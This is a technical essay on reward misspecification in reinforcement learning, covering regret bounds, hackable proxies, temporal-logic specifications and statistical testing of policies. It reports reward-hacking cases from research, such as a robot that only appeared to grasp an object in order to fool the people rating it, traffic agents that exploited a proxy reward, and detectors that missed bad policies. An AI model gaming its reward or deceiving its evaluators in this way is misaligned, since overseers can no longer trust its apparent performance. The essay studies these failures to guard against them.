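Value iteration and retraining with other learners can expose a bad reward. A guarantee would go further and prove, before deployment, that the policy does nearly as well at the task as any policy could. The proof takes three lines, but its premises are hard to establish.

### The argument

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the reward, and $J_M(\pi)$ for its expected score on the task metric. Suppose two things hold:

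- Return and metric differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, so $|J_r(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \leq \varepsilon$.
- The learned policy $\hat\pi$ comes within $\delta$ of the best possible return.

Let $\pi_M$ be the policy that is best by the metric. Then

$$J_M(\hat\pi) \;\geq\; J_r(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon$$
$$\;\geq\; J_r(\pi_M) - \delta - \varepsilon$$
$$\;\geq\; J_M(\pi_M) - \varepsilon - \delta - \varepsilon$$

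The top and bottom lines use the closeness of the return to the metric. The middle line uses the quality of the learner and the fact that $\pi_M$ can't earn more than the best possible return. The regret, $J_M(\pi_M) - J_M(\hat\pi)$, is therefore at most $2\varepsilon + \delta$. These quantities are all averages over runs in one environment, so the conclusion covers deployment only under the unstated premise that deployment matches training.

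The factor of 2 is unavoidable. Suppose policy A succeeds 80% of the time, policy B succeeds 60% of the time, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Both policies may score 0.7 under the reward, so a perfect learner could return either one. If it returns B, the success rate is 0.2 lower than A's, which is $2\varepsilon$.

If the best policy succeeds 98% of the time and the designer needs 95%, then $2\varepsilon + \delta$ can be at most 0.03, for instance with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01. The designer may first rescale and shift the return to match the metric, since this doesn't change which policies are best. Regret is measured against the best policy, so if no policy succeeds more than 30% of the time, a policy with zero regret still fails most runs.

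The argument needs more than a valid reward. Suppose a reward gives the right policy a return of 1 and a useless one 0.99, while the metric gives them 1 and 0. The reward is valid because its best policy is the right one, but a learner with $\delta = 0.01$ may return the useless policy.

The proof uses closeness at only two policies. The reward must not overrate the policy that training produces or underrate the best one. But the designer doesn't know either policy in advance, so the premise has to cover every policy.

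### A reward close to the task for every policy

Small errors per step can add up to a large $\varepsilon$. Suppose the metric is a discounted sum of true rewards between 0 and 1, and the written reward is off by up to 0.01 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the errors can add up to $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, so the bound permits a regret of 2, out of a maximum score of 100. That is tolerable, but hand-written rewards are often much further off. The reward from the CARLA driving simulator gave about 501 to a car that crashes halfway and 0 to a parked one. If the metric ranks the parked car at least as high as the one that crashes, it must differ from this reward by 250 or more on one of them. A completed trip earned about 1,000, so the permitted regret, $2\varepsilon$, is at least half the value of a completed trip.

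A designer might hope for a different property, that raising the return never lowers the task score, however large the gap between them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives this property a formal definition. Two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

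Otherwise they are *unhackable*. Ties are harmless, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some differences that matter, as long as it never reverses one.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, with a true reward of 1 for each room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no combination that scores higher on the proxy has a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

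These harmless proxies exist only because the robot's choices are all or nothing. Suppose the robot can also act at random, and the proxy is the one that ignores the kitchen. The proxy gives 0.1 to a robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else, and 0 to a robot that cleans the kitchen every day. The true reward gives them 0.1 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

The main theorem generalises this. In any finite environment, if two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, then either they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start of a run and then stick to one of two policies. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. By mixing these two,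 the agent can reach any point on the scale from worst to best, and it reaches the same point under both rewards. If another policy lay 30% of the way up by the proxy and 70% of the way up by the true reward, an even mixture would lie at 50% on both scales, making it better than that policy by the proxy but worse by the true reward. The rewards would then be hackable, so every policy must lie at the same point on both scales, which means the rewards rank all policies identically.

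The paper proves the same for ordinary policies, which choose at random at each step. The result also holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the best by the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy has a low return and a high true value, even when training would never find that policy. The paper's example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition also counts reversals of any size. The paper suggests ignoring small ones, and $\varepsilon$ limits their size, because a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the metric for every policy can only reverse pairs that differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out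 useful proxies, but it does mean that a designer who can't copy the true ranking exactly has to know how large the reversals are.

That is hard to find out. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. No useful $\varepsilon$ exists for such a proxy unless something keeps the policy away from those states.

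### Agreement on the runs someone has seen

A designer can check whether the reward agrees with the metric on a collection of runs, but this is weak evidence about a policy that behaves differently. Suppose return and metric both lie between 0 and 1 and agree exactly on every kind of run in the collection. If 30% of a new policy's runs are of a kind not in the collection, its average return can differ from its average metric by as much as 0.3. If all of them are, the averages can differ by as much as 1, which was already the limit without the check.

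Training makes unfamiliar runs likely because it searches for behaviour that earns more reward. The arm in the cube example raised the cube to 80 cm only after it had learned to lift, so no earlier run could have revealed that fault. The relearners in McKinney and colleagues' work also started with behaviour that was rare in the learned reward's training data.

A learned reward with a low average error on its training data has the same weakness. Suppose a program chooses between answers A and B, and it chose B in one of every 100 cases in the training data. The true reward is 0.9 for A and 0 for B, but the learned reward is 0.9 for A and 1 for B. The mean squared error on the training data is only 0.01, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always picks B and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9. If B had appeared once in a million cases, the error would be one in a million and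 the policy would lose just as much reward.

To rule this out, a bound has to include how well the data cover the new policy's choices. Let $e$ be the mean squared error on the data, and suppose the learned policy and the best policy each take any action at most $C$ times as often as the policy that collected the data. Their mean squared errors are then at most $Ce$, so the average gap between predicted and true reward is at most $\sqrt{Ce}$. Putting that in place of $\varepsilon$ gives

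$$\text{regret} \leq 2\sqrt{Ce} + \delta$$

In the example, $C = 100$ and $e = 0.01$, so the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because no answer can earn more than 1.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a coverage argument of this kind to bound regret in terms of prediction error. It studies single decisions, in which a program sees a context such as a prompt, chooses one action and receives a reward. Only the differences in reward between actions within a context affect the choice, so an error that adds the same offset to every answer to a prompt is harmless. Potential-based shaping is harmless for a similar reason. When the model can't represent such offsets, predicting the rewards themselves leaves a term in the paper's error bound that more data doesn't remove. Predicting differences between rewards removes that term. For linear models, neither method is always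 better, because the differences can be harder to estimate.

Other recent bounds assume a limit on the worst-case error. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), which also studies single decisions, limits how far the best available model of the reward can be from the truth for every pair of context and action. The analysis adds that limit to the regret at each step, so the bound on total regret keeps growing for as long as the program runs. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies training that penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy. Its proof also uses an error limit that holds for all actions. These results show how regret depends on the size of the error, but someone still has to supply that size, and a person who has tuned a reward by watching runs doesn't have it.

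### Repairing the reward where it overrates

Another approach is to look for the reward errors that matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that learns a correction to add to a hand-written reward. The method trains a policy on the current reward and shows a judge pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy that the designer supplies. The judge's preferences determine the correction, then the cycle repeats. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's.

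This fits the two-policy form of the argument well. If the written reward is never lower than the true one, it can't underrate the best policy. The regret is then at most $\delta$ plus the amount by which the written reward overrates the learned policy, and the judge examines that policy's runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high, though their method doesn't depend on this being true.

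They prove a regret bound for a variant that explores more deliberately. The bound matches that of an earlier preference-learning method up to constant factors. Total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a finite environment and a true return that is a weighted sum of known features of a run. Their experiments on reward-hacking benchmarks go beyond that setting, and in them the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. A program generated those preferences from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people make systematic mistakes.

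### A learner that gets near the best return

For small, finite environments, theory can supply the $\delta$. A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, if, for any tolerance $\delta$ and failure probability $\eta$ chosen in advance, the learned policy is within $\delta$ of the best with probability at least $1-\eta$ after a known number of steps. That number may depend on $\delta$, $\eta$, and how many states and actions there are, but not on the unknown transition probabilities, so we can calculate when the agent has trained long enough.

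The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) explains that such algorithms exist for discounted reward. They try the actions often enough to estimate the transition probabilities, then find the best policy for the estimated environment. This works because a small error in the probabilities changes a policy's discounted return only slightly. Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent must look. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds at most about 0.004 to a return that can reach 100.

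With such an algorithm, the regret is at most $2\varepsilon + \delta$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. But the required number of steps grows with the number of states. The Hungry Thirsty gridworld has at most 64 states, while a robot with ten joints, each described by one of 100 angles, has $10^{20}$, without counting speeds or camera images.

Q-learning with a table has a weaker property. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) restates the known result that it converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action there forever. This gives no $\delta$ at any particular time. The deep Q-network, the best-known version with a neural network, lacks even that guarantee, and its value estimates can diverge. Networks are popular because they can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones, which makes large problems manageable,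 but the proofs for tables rely on a separate entry for every state.

For a trained network, $\delta$ is therefore usually unknown. Finding a policy with a higher return shows that $\delta$ was at least the difference in return, but failing to find one doesn't prove that $\delta$ is small. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* mentions a 2021 case in which researchers working on HalfCheetah, the simulated running task, found a policy that turned cartwheels and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. The earlier policies had been much further from the best possible return than their learning curves could have shown.

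Sometimes the reward formula gives an upper bound on the return. In the cube example, the final reward can't exceed 2.5 per step, or 500 per run. If the arm averages 450, it is within 50 of the best possible return, whatever algorithm trained it. Such a bound is useful when near-perfect scores are possible, but many rewards have no bound that a policy could get close to. For example, the top speed in a driving reward is a poor guide to what is achievable in traffic.

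Reducing $\delta$ tightens the bound but doesn't always improve the policy. In the Atari case that Leike and colleagues reproduced, the game score collapsed as the agent got better at earning the learned reward. This doesn't violate the bound, which permits such a collapse when $\varepsilon$ is large.

### Deployment that matches training

Suppose moving from the training environment to the deployment environment changes any policy's task score by at most $\kappa$. The learned policy may lose $\kappa$ in the move, and the best policy may gain as much, so the regret in deployment is at most

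$$2\varepsilon + \delta + 2\kappa$$

If the three quantities get equal limits, a designer who can accept a drop of 3 percentage points in the success rate would have to keep each one at 0.006 or below.

Even small differences at each step can make $\kappa$ large. Suppose that for every state and action, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator and the real robot move to different next states. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one difference is up to about 18%. A policy's success rate could change by as much as 18 points, and the bound would allow a regret of 36 points from this source alone. The actual loss will often be much smaller, since many differences don't matter and a policy can recover from others, but proving that requires knowledge of the policy and the environment.

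Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that a policy's discounted return changes continuously with the transition probabilities, so a sufficiently close simulator is good enough. But continuity doesn't help with situations that training left out. For example, no small adjustment turns a map on which P23's reward works into one on which it fails. People may also react to the policy once it is deployed, as drivers do when they learn that a self-driving car always gives way. The transition probabilities then depend on the policy, so a measurement of $\kappa$ made before deployment no longer applies.

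### Stating the task in logic

If the trouble is in turning a task into numbers, a designer could instead state the task in a formal language and train the agent to satisfy the statement. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), a common choice, adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For a warehouse robot, Jothimurugan and colleagues write "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles". Every run either satisfies such a specification or doesn't, and the best policy is the one most likely to satisfy it. The specification then serves as the task metric, and the designer doesn't have to weigh competing objectives.

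A logical statement can also describe tasks that depend on the past. If a robot has to go to a target and come back, it passes through the same corridor twice, and the right action there depends on whether it is going or returning. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't distinguish the two passes. Abel and colleagues had proved that rewards of this form can't express some tasks, and this is an everyday example.

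Camacho and colleagues solve this with a *reward machine*, which tracks the agent's progress and selects a reward function accordingly. In one of their examples, an agent in a game must collect wood and iron in either order and then use a factory. The machine needs five states, for having nothing, wood only, iron only, both, and a finished product. It gives a reward when the agent reaches the last state. The agent's state now includes the machine's, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train the agent. Software can translate formulas into reward machines automatically, although in the worst case their size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

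People can still specify the wrong thing. Camacho and colleagues translate "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" as "always, if it is night, the agent is in the shed". An agent that sets off for the shed at nightfall violates the literal formula. The non-experts in the study by Rani and colleagues often made mistakes even when listing facts that should be true at the end, which is simpler than writing temporal logic. The symbols in a formula also need detectors, and an agent can fool those as easily as it can fool the sensors behind a reward.

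### Why discounting gets "eventually" wrong

Most learning algorithms need a reward, so a natural plan is to translate the specification into one. The tutorial's opening example shows how this can fail. An agent has to reach a goal eventually and may take as long as it likes. It starts with two options:

- A gamble takes it to the goal or into a trap at once, with a probability of 0.5 each.
- A waiting room can't trap it. At every step it moves on to the goal with a small probability $p$, and otherwise it stays.

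Waiting is clearly the better choice, because the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. Now reward the agent with 1 for every step it spends at the goal, and take $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.01$. Arriving at step $k$ is worth $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. The gamble arrives at step 1 half the time, so its return is

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)} = \frac{0.9}{0.2} = 4.5$$

The agent that waits enters the waiting room at step 1 and arrives at step $k \geq 2$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-2}p$. Summing over all $k$ gives

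$$\frac{p\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma p)} = \frac{0.0081}{0.0109} \approx 0.74$$

The reward therefore favours the policy that fails half the time, by a factor of six. The wait lasts 100 steps on average, and by then discounting has removed almost all the value of arriving.

Waiting has the higher return when the discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than $1/(1+p)$, which is about 0.9901 here. At the usual 0.99, the gamble still has the higher return, 49.5 against 49.3. For any $\gamma$ the designer chooses, the gamble also has the higher return if $p$ is small enough. A designer who knew $p$ could set $\gamma$ high enough, but in reinforcement learning the transition probabilities are unknown. Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some specifications no discounted reward works in all environments, even if it can depend on the agent's whole history.

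### No PAC algorithm for "eventually reach the goal"

No algorithm can offer a PAC guarantee for "eventually reach the goal", even if it works directly on the specification instead of going through a discounted reward. The tutorial proves this with two nearly identical environments. The version of the proof here also covers policies that act at random.

In both environments, the agent can press a button in the start state, or walk through a one-way door into a second room and wait there. In the first environment, the button never works, but an agent in the second room reaches the goal with a tiny probability $x$ at each step. In the second environment, each press of the button leads to the goal with probability $x$, and the agent can never reach the goal from the second room. Each environment has a perfect policy, which is to go through the door and wait in the first and to keep pressing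 the button in the second.

Suppose a PAC algorithm exists. For three states and two actions, it needs some fixed number of steps $N$, which doesn't depend on $x$. If $N$ is a million and $x$ is one in a billion, the chance of seeing the goal during training is at most 0.001. So the algorithm almost always gets the same data in both environments and has no basis for returning different policies.

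Let $b$ be the probability with which the returned policy uses the door at each step in the start state. If $b = 0$, the agent never reaches the goal in the first environment. If $b > 0$, then in the second environment it sooner or later goes through the door, and its chance of reaching the goal first is

$$\frac{(1-b)\,x}{b + (1-b)\,x}$$

This approaches zero as $x$ becomes much smaller than $b$. Picking $b$ at random doesn't help, because one of the two outcomes, $b = 0$ or $b > 0$, must still occur at least half the time. For small enough $x$, the algorithm therefore fails almost completely in one of the two environments with probability about one half or more. A PAC algorithm would have to meet any bound on the failure probability, however low, so none exists.

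Discounted reward does have PAC algorithms, but in the same two environments they can meet their guarantee by returning a policy that never reaches the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $x$ at one in a billion and a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, even the best policy has an expected return of only about 0.00001, so a policy that never reaches the goal falls short by only that much. The guarantee is possible because discounting makes distant success almost worthless.

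Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. Jothimurugan and colleagues list algorithms that must be given a lower limit on all non-zero transition probabilities, the layout of the environment, or a bound on how long runs take. If the designer knew that $x$ was at least 0.001, a few thousand attempts at each route would be enough to choose between them.

### Setting a deadline

A fixed deadline also restores the guarantee. If the specification depends only on the first $H$ steps, the designer can give a reward of 1 after step $H$ when the run satisfies the specification, and 0 otherwise. The expected return then equals the probability of success. As long as the specification captures what the designer wants, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the PAC results for finite environments give $\delta$.

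The deadline becomes part of the task, and the designer has to choose it. In the waiting-room example with $p = 0.01$, an agent that waits reaches the goal within 50 steps with probability $1 - 0.99^{49} \approx 0.39$, so gambling is better. With a deadline of 100 steps, waiting succeeds with probability 0.63 and is better than gambling. Waiting becomes the better choice once the deadline reaches 70 steps. A deadline is reasonable for a delivery robot, since deliveries should arrive within a limited time, but a task such as patrolling a building indefinitely has no natural deadline.

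The practical drawback is that the reward is as sparse as it can be, and the more parts the task has, the less often an untrained agent succeeds by chance. Adding shaping that isn't potential-based may stop the reward from matching the specification. The agent's state also has to include the time left and its progress so far, which increases the number of states and therefore the number of steps a PAC algorithm needs.

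Sequential tasks add another difficulty. In the tutorial's warehouse, a robot must visit either of two corners and then a final region, but only one corner has a direct path to that region. Because both corners earn the same reward, the robot may learn to go to the one without a direct path and get stuck there. DIRL, a method Jothimurugan and colleagues developed in 2021, splits such a task into subtasks and trains a separate policy for each. It estimates how often each policy succeeds and chooses the route with the highest product of success rates. A route whose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time scores 72%.

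In the warehouse, DIRL scaled to longer sequences of subtasks than rival methods. But even with a deadline and an exact specification, it is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It trains each subtask from the states in which the previous policy leaves the robot, and a different way of doing the earlier subtask might have made the later one easier.

### Training against tests

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) proposes writing tests before training a policy, much as software developers often write tests before writing a program. The designer writes *pass-fail tests*, which define success for a whole run, and *indicative tests*, which measure quantities that may help learning. For a simulated walker that has to run, the pass-fail tests set thresholds for its height, its speed and how upright its torso is. The aim is a policy whose runs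 all pass every pass-fail test.

The paper has a theorem about progress towards this aim. It assumes a distance between runs, and a return function that never gives a run a lower return than another run farther from the set of passing runs. Training starts from a policy $\pi_1$ and produces a new policy $\pi_2$ by reweighting its runs:

$$\pi_2(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_1(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(R(\tau)/\alpha\big)$$

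Here $R(\tau)$ is the return of a run, $\alpha$ controls how strongly returns affect the result, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem's conclusion is that $\pi_2$ is no farther than $\pi_1$ from the set of policies that always pass.

Suppose 10% of the runs pass and have a return of 1, the rest fail and have a return of 0, and $\alpha = 1$. After reweighting, about 23% of the runs pass. The theorem captures this shift towards better runs, but "no farther" also allows for no movement. A return function that gives every run the same value meets the assumption and leaves the policy unchanged. The theorem gives no rate of improvement and no limit on the final failure rate. A policy can also get closer to passing without ever passing a test. Finally, the formula assumes that training can freely change the probability of any run, which is strictly true only in an environment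 without chance, because a policy controls its actions but not chance events.

The assumption is hard to satisfy because the set of passing runs is unknown during training. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the distance with a series of rules for deciding which of two runs is closer to that set. A run that passes more tests counts as closer. If two runs pass the same number, the one that passes a harder test counts as closer, and the indicative tests break any remaining ties. One network learns a return from these comparisons, and another divides it into rewards for single steps. The rules are sensible, but they aren't guaranteed to agree with the distance in the theorem. For example, a car that passes four of five tests but crashes would count as closer to success than one that narrowly fails two comfort tests.

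The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. On simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat training on the benchmark's hand-written reward when both used the algorithm SAC. With PPO, it did about as well on several tasks and clearly worse on others. On the running task, the benchmark's reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the policy trained on it ran upright but too low. The policy trained on tests met the thresholds for both height and uprightness at the same speed, though less steadily. The designer had to choose only thresholds, not weights, and thresholds are easier to judge from a description of the task.

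Yu and colleagues built their tests from the same measurements as the benchmark's reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would think of the right tests for a new task. But unlike a shaping term, a pass-fail test is still useful after training, because anyone can run the trained policy, count how often it passes and put a statistical bound on its failure rate without knowing $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$.

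## What watching and testing a policy can show

Counting a finished policy's failures over many runs gives a bound on its failure rate, whatever reward and learning algorithm produced it. The count gives no bound on regret, because it doesn't show how well some other policy might have done.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose a policy fails each run with probability $p$. It then gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.03$ and $n = 100$, that is about 4.8%, so a clean record would be a surprise. The usual 95% upper limit, $p_U$, is the failure rate at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

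$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The designer in the cube example stopped after 20 successes in 20 runs, but a policy that drops the cube in almost one run out of seven could also produce that result. In a test of 100 runs, a single failure raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3.0% to 4.7%.

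The same arithmetic works for distance if crashes happen at a steady average rate. Showing that a car crashes less than once per 2,000 km, roughly the rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk teenagers, would take about 6,000 km of driving without a crash.

The 95% means that the method gives a false limit in at most 5% of tests, not that this policy has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below the limit. If a designer's training method nearly always produces policies that fail 5% of the time, a policy with 100 clean runs may well be one of those policies that avoided failure by chance.

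### When the arithmetic applies

The limit holds only if the runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations as deployment. The judge must also recognise every failure, and the policy must stay the same.

Suppose a robot makes ten runs in each of ten rooms, and whether it fails depends entirely on the room. The 100 runs then provide only ten independent observations. If the robot never fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still 26%.

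The mix of situations tested can matter even more. In Hungry Thirsty, 100 runs without a failure on maps with food and water in adjacent corners put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for those maps. But a third of the possible placements put food and water in opposite corners. If the agent fails on all of those, its overall failure rate could be as high as 35%.

A judge who overlooks half of all failures at random doubles the upper limit on the failure rate, from 3% to 6%. If the judge always overlooks one kind of failure, no number of runs can establish an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

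Finally, a clean test record applies only to the network weights that were tested. Training again on the same reward, even if only the random seed changes, produces a different policy that has not been tested. A policy that keeps learning after deployment also becomes a different, untested policy.

### Testing one policy after another

Trial-and-error design replaces the policy again and again, which weakens the evidence even for the final version. Suppose a designer trains up to 20 policies in turn, runs each one 50 times and stops at the first that has no failures. Suppose also that none of the revisions helps, so every policy fails 5% of the time. A given policy gets through its test with probability $0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

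$$1 - (1 - 0.077)^{20} \approx 0.80$$

The designer will therefore probably end up with a clean record, and will naturally credit the last revision.

In this example, the 5.8% upper limit on the failure rate, calculated from 50 clean runs, happens to be correct. If every policy failed 6% of the time, the limit would be wrong, but the designer would still have a 60% chance of finding a policy with a clean record. The method was supposed to keep the chance of such an error below 5%.

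The remedy is to stop revising, pick one policy and test it on new runs that played no part in picking it. This can take a long time. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 250 hours on a robot that needs five minutes for each run and reset. To be likely to pass, the policy also has to fail much less often than that. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has only a 5% chance of passing, and one that fails once in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of failing the test.

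A designer whose policy fails the final test will want to revise it and test again. They can allow for this by dividing up the 5%, with 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on. The chances of a false limit then add up to less than 5%, however many tests there are. Establishing a limit of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 3,700 clean runs at the first test and 9,900 at the tenth. Each test needs new situations, because a designer who has seen the policy fail on certain maps can tune the next policy to those maps.

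### What observers miss

Often a person judges the policy by watching video of it. People notice faults that nobody thought to measure. For example, two raters recognised that policies with good benchmark scores were thrashing about instead of walking. But someone who watches 20 runs has about a 2% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

Some costs don't appear in what an observer sees, no matter how long the observer watches. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to give insulin to a simulated patient, rewarding them for lowering the patient's health risk. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin. At about \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall, which matters to a patient who can barely afford it. Anyone judging the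 policies by blood sugar alone would have seen only an improvement.

Behaviour can also look right because training selected it for its appearance. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from people's choices between short video clips. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth.

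A second camera or a touch sensor would probably have shown that this robot was not doing the task, but more footage from the same camera would not have. The reward came from the same people who judged the clips, so training favoured whatever fooled them. A designer who adjusts a reward by hand until the video looks right selects in the same way, but from far fewer attempts.

### Faults that appear only in stronger agents

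A fault may be absent from every agent the designer has watched and still appear in the next one. To study this, Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations. They trained agents on each one and scored them with a separate "true" reward. Within each simulation, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall? |
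|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed used in place of commute time | Abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Abruptly |
| COVID policy | Health costs weighted too little | No |
| COVID policy | Political cost left out | Abruptly |
| Atari game | Smooth movement weighted too little | No |
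| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk used in place of cost | Gradually |

A learned policy rewarded for average traffic speed controlled cars joining a busy highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway no longer had to brake and greatly outnumbered those on the ramp. But the average commute became much longer, because people were stuck on the ramp. A designer who had tuned this reward with a small network would have seen sensible merging.

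Training time and the precision of the agent's actions mattered as well as size. In the Atari game, with a reward that penalised jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true one.

Checking that the reward agrees with the task metric can fail to warn a designer that a policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward. Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 runs of each policy they examined. The correlation was usually positive, even for trained policies that were exploiting the flaw. It was negative only when the reward used average speed instead of commute time.

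These experiments can't show how often such falls happen in practice, because the researchers chose both the flaws and the true rewards. A richer patient, for example, might prefer the insulin policy that costs more. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm as networks grew, and with the shooting penalty, larger networks typically scored better in the game as well. Still, if a small or briefly trained agent shows no problems in a test, that is weak evidence that a stronger one won't. This matters whenever designers train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward.

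Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked. They tested three detectors on 74 policies from five of the traffic and COVID setups. One of the researchers had labelled 38 of these policies as problematic. They measured how often a detector gave a random bad policy a higher anomaly score than a random good one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The best result was 88.9%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one setup, so a designer wouldn't know in advance which one to rely on.

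### Searching for situations where the reward fails

Random testing rarely turns up rare problems, so it makes sense to look for them deliberately. This is the purpose of *assisted reward design*, the method that He and Dragan tested with 14 robotics experts. As in inverse reward design, a program treats the reward a designer has written as evidence about the one they intended. It keeps a large sample of candidate weights that could explain the designer's choices so far. It then draws some possible environments and picks the one where the designer's next answer should narrow down the candidates the most:

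$$f(M) = H(w \mid \text{answers so far}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{answers so far and an answer for } M)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $M$ here is an environment rather than the task metric. Suppose two equally likely sets of weights remain, which is one bit of uncertainty. The designer's answer gives no information in an environment where both sets send the car along the same path, but it can give up to one bit where one set makes the car overtake and the other makes it wait. The designer looks at the car's behaviour in the chosen environment and revises the weights, and the program then updates its sample.

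The candidate rewards disagree where earlier tests left the reward undetermined, and the current reward is often wrong in those places, so the chosen environments can expose failures even though the formula has no term for failure. In trials with simulated designers, these environments exposed larger errors than random ones or ones with the most traffic and obstacles nearby. In one of them, an almost empty road with two other cars, the car being tested crashed.

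Engineers often search for situations in which a policy breaks any of a list of rules, but He and Dragan argue that this search is too narrow. In some of the environments that their experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the study's seven rules. In several of these, it narrowly avoided a collision.

The method can miss failures, and He and Dragan list the lack of a formal guarantee among its limitations. It can only propose environments from a supplied collection, so it can't test a road layout missing from that collection. It also has to work out the best behaviour for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. That was feasible with a fast planner in a simple driving simulation, but with reinforcement learning each combination would need its own training run.

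The results of such a search can't go into the clean-run formula either. The program picks environments because they are informative, so a car that fails in half of them may fail very rarely on real roads. A designer can use the search to improve the reward, but still needs a random test at the end to estimate the failure rate.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward's ranking of runs with a person's, and its score depends on which runs are included. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ in kind, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, the scores from 12 such runs correlated highly with the scores from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that, for tasks without an end, potential-based shaping never changes the score if all the runs start in the same way. A designer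 can then add such shaping without checking the reward again.

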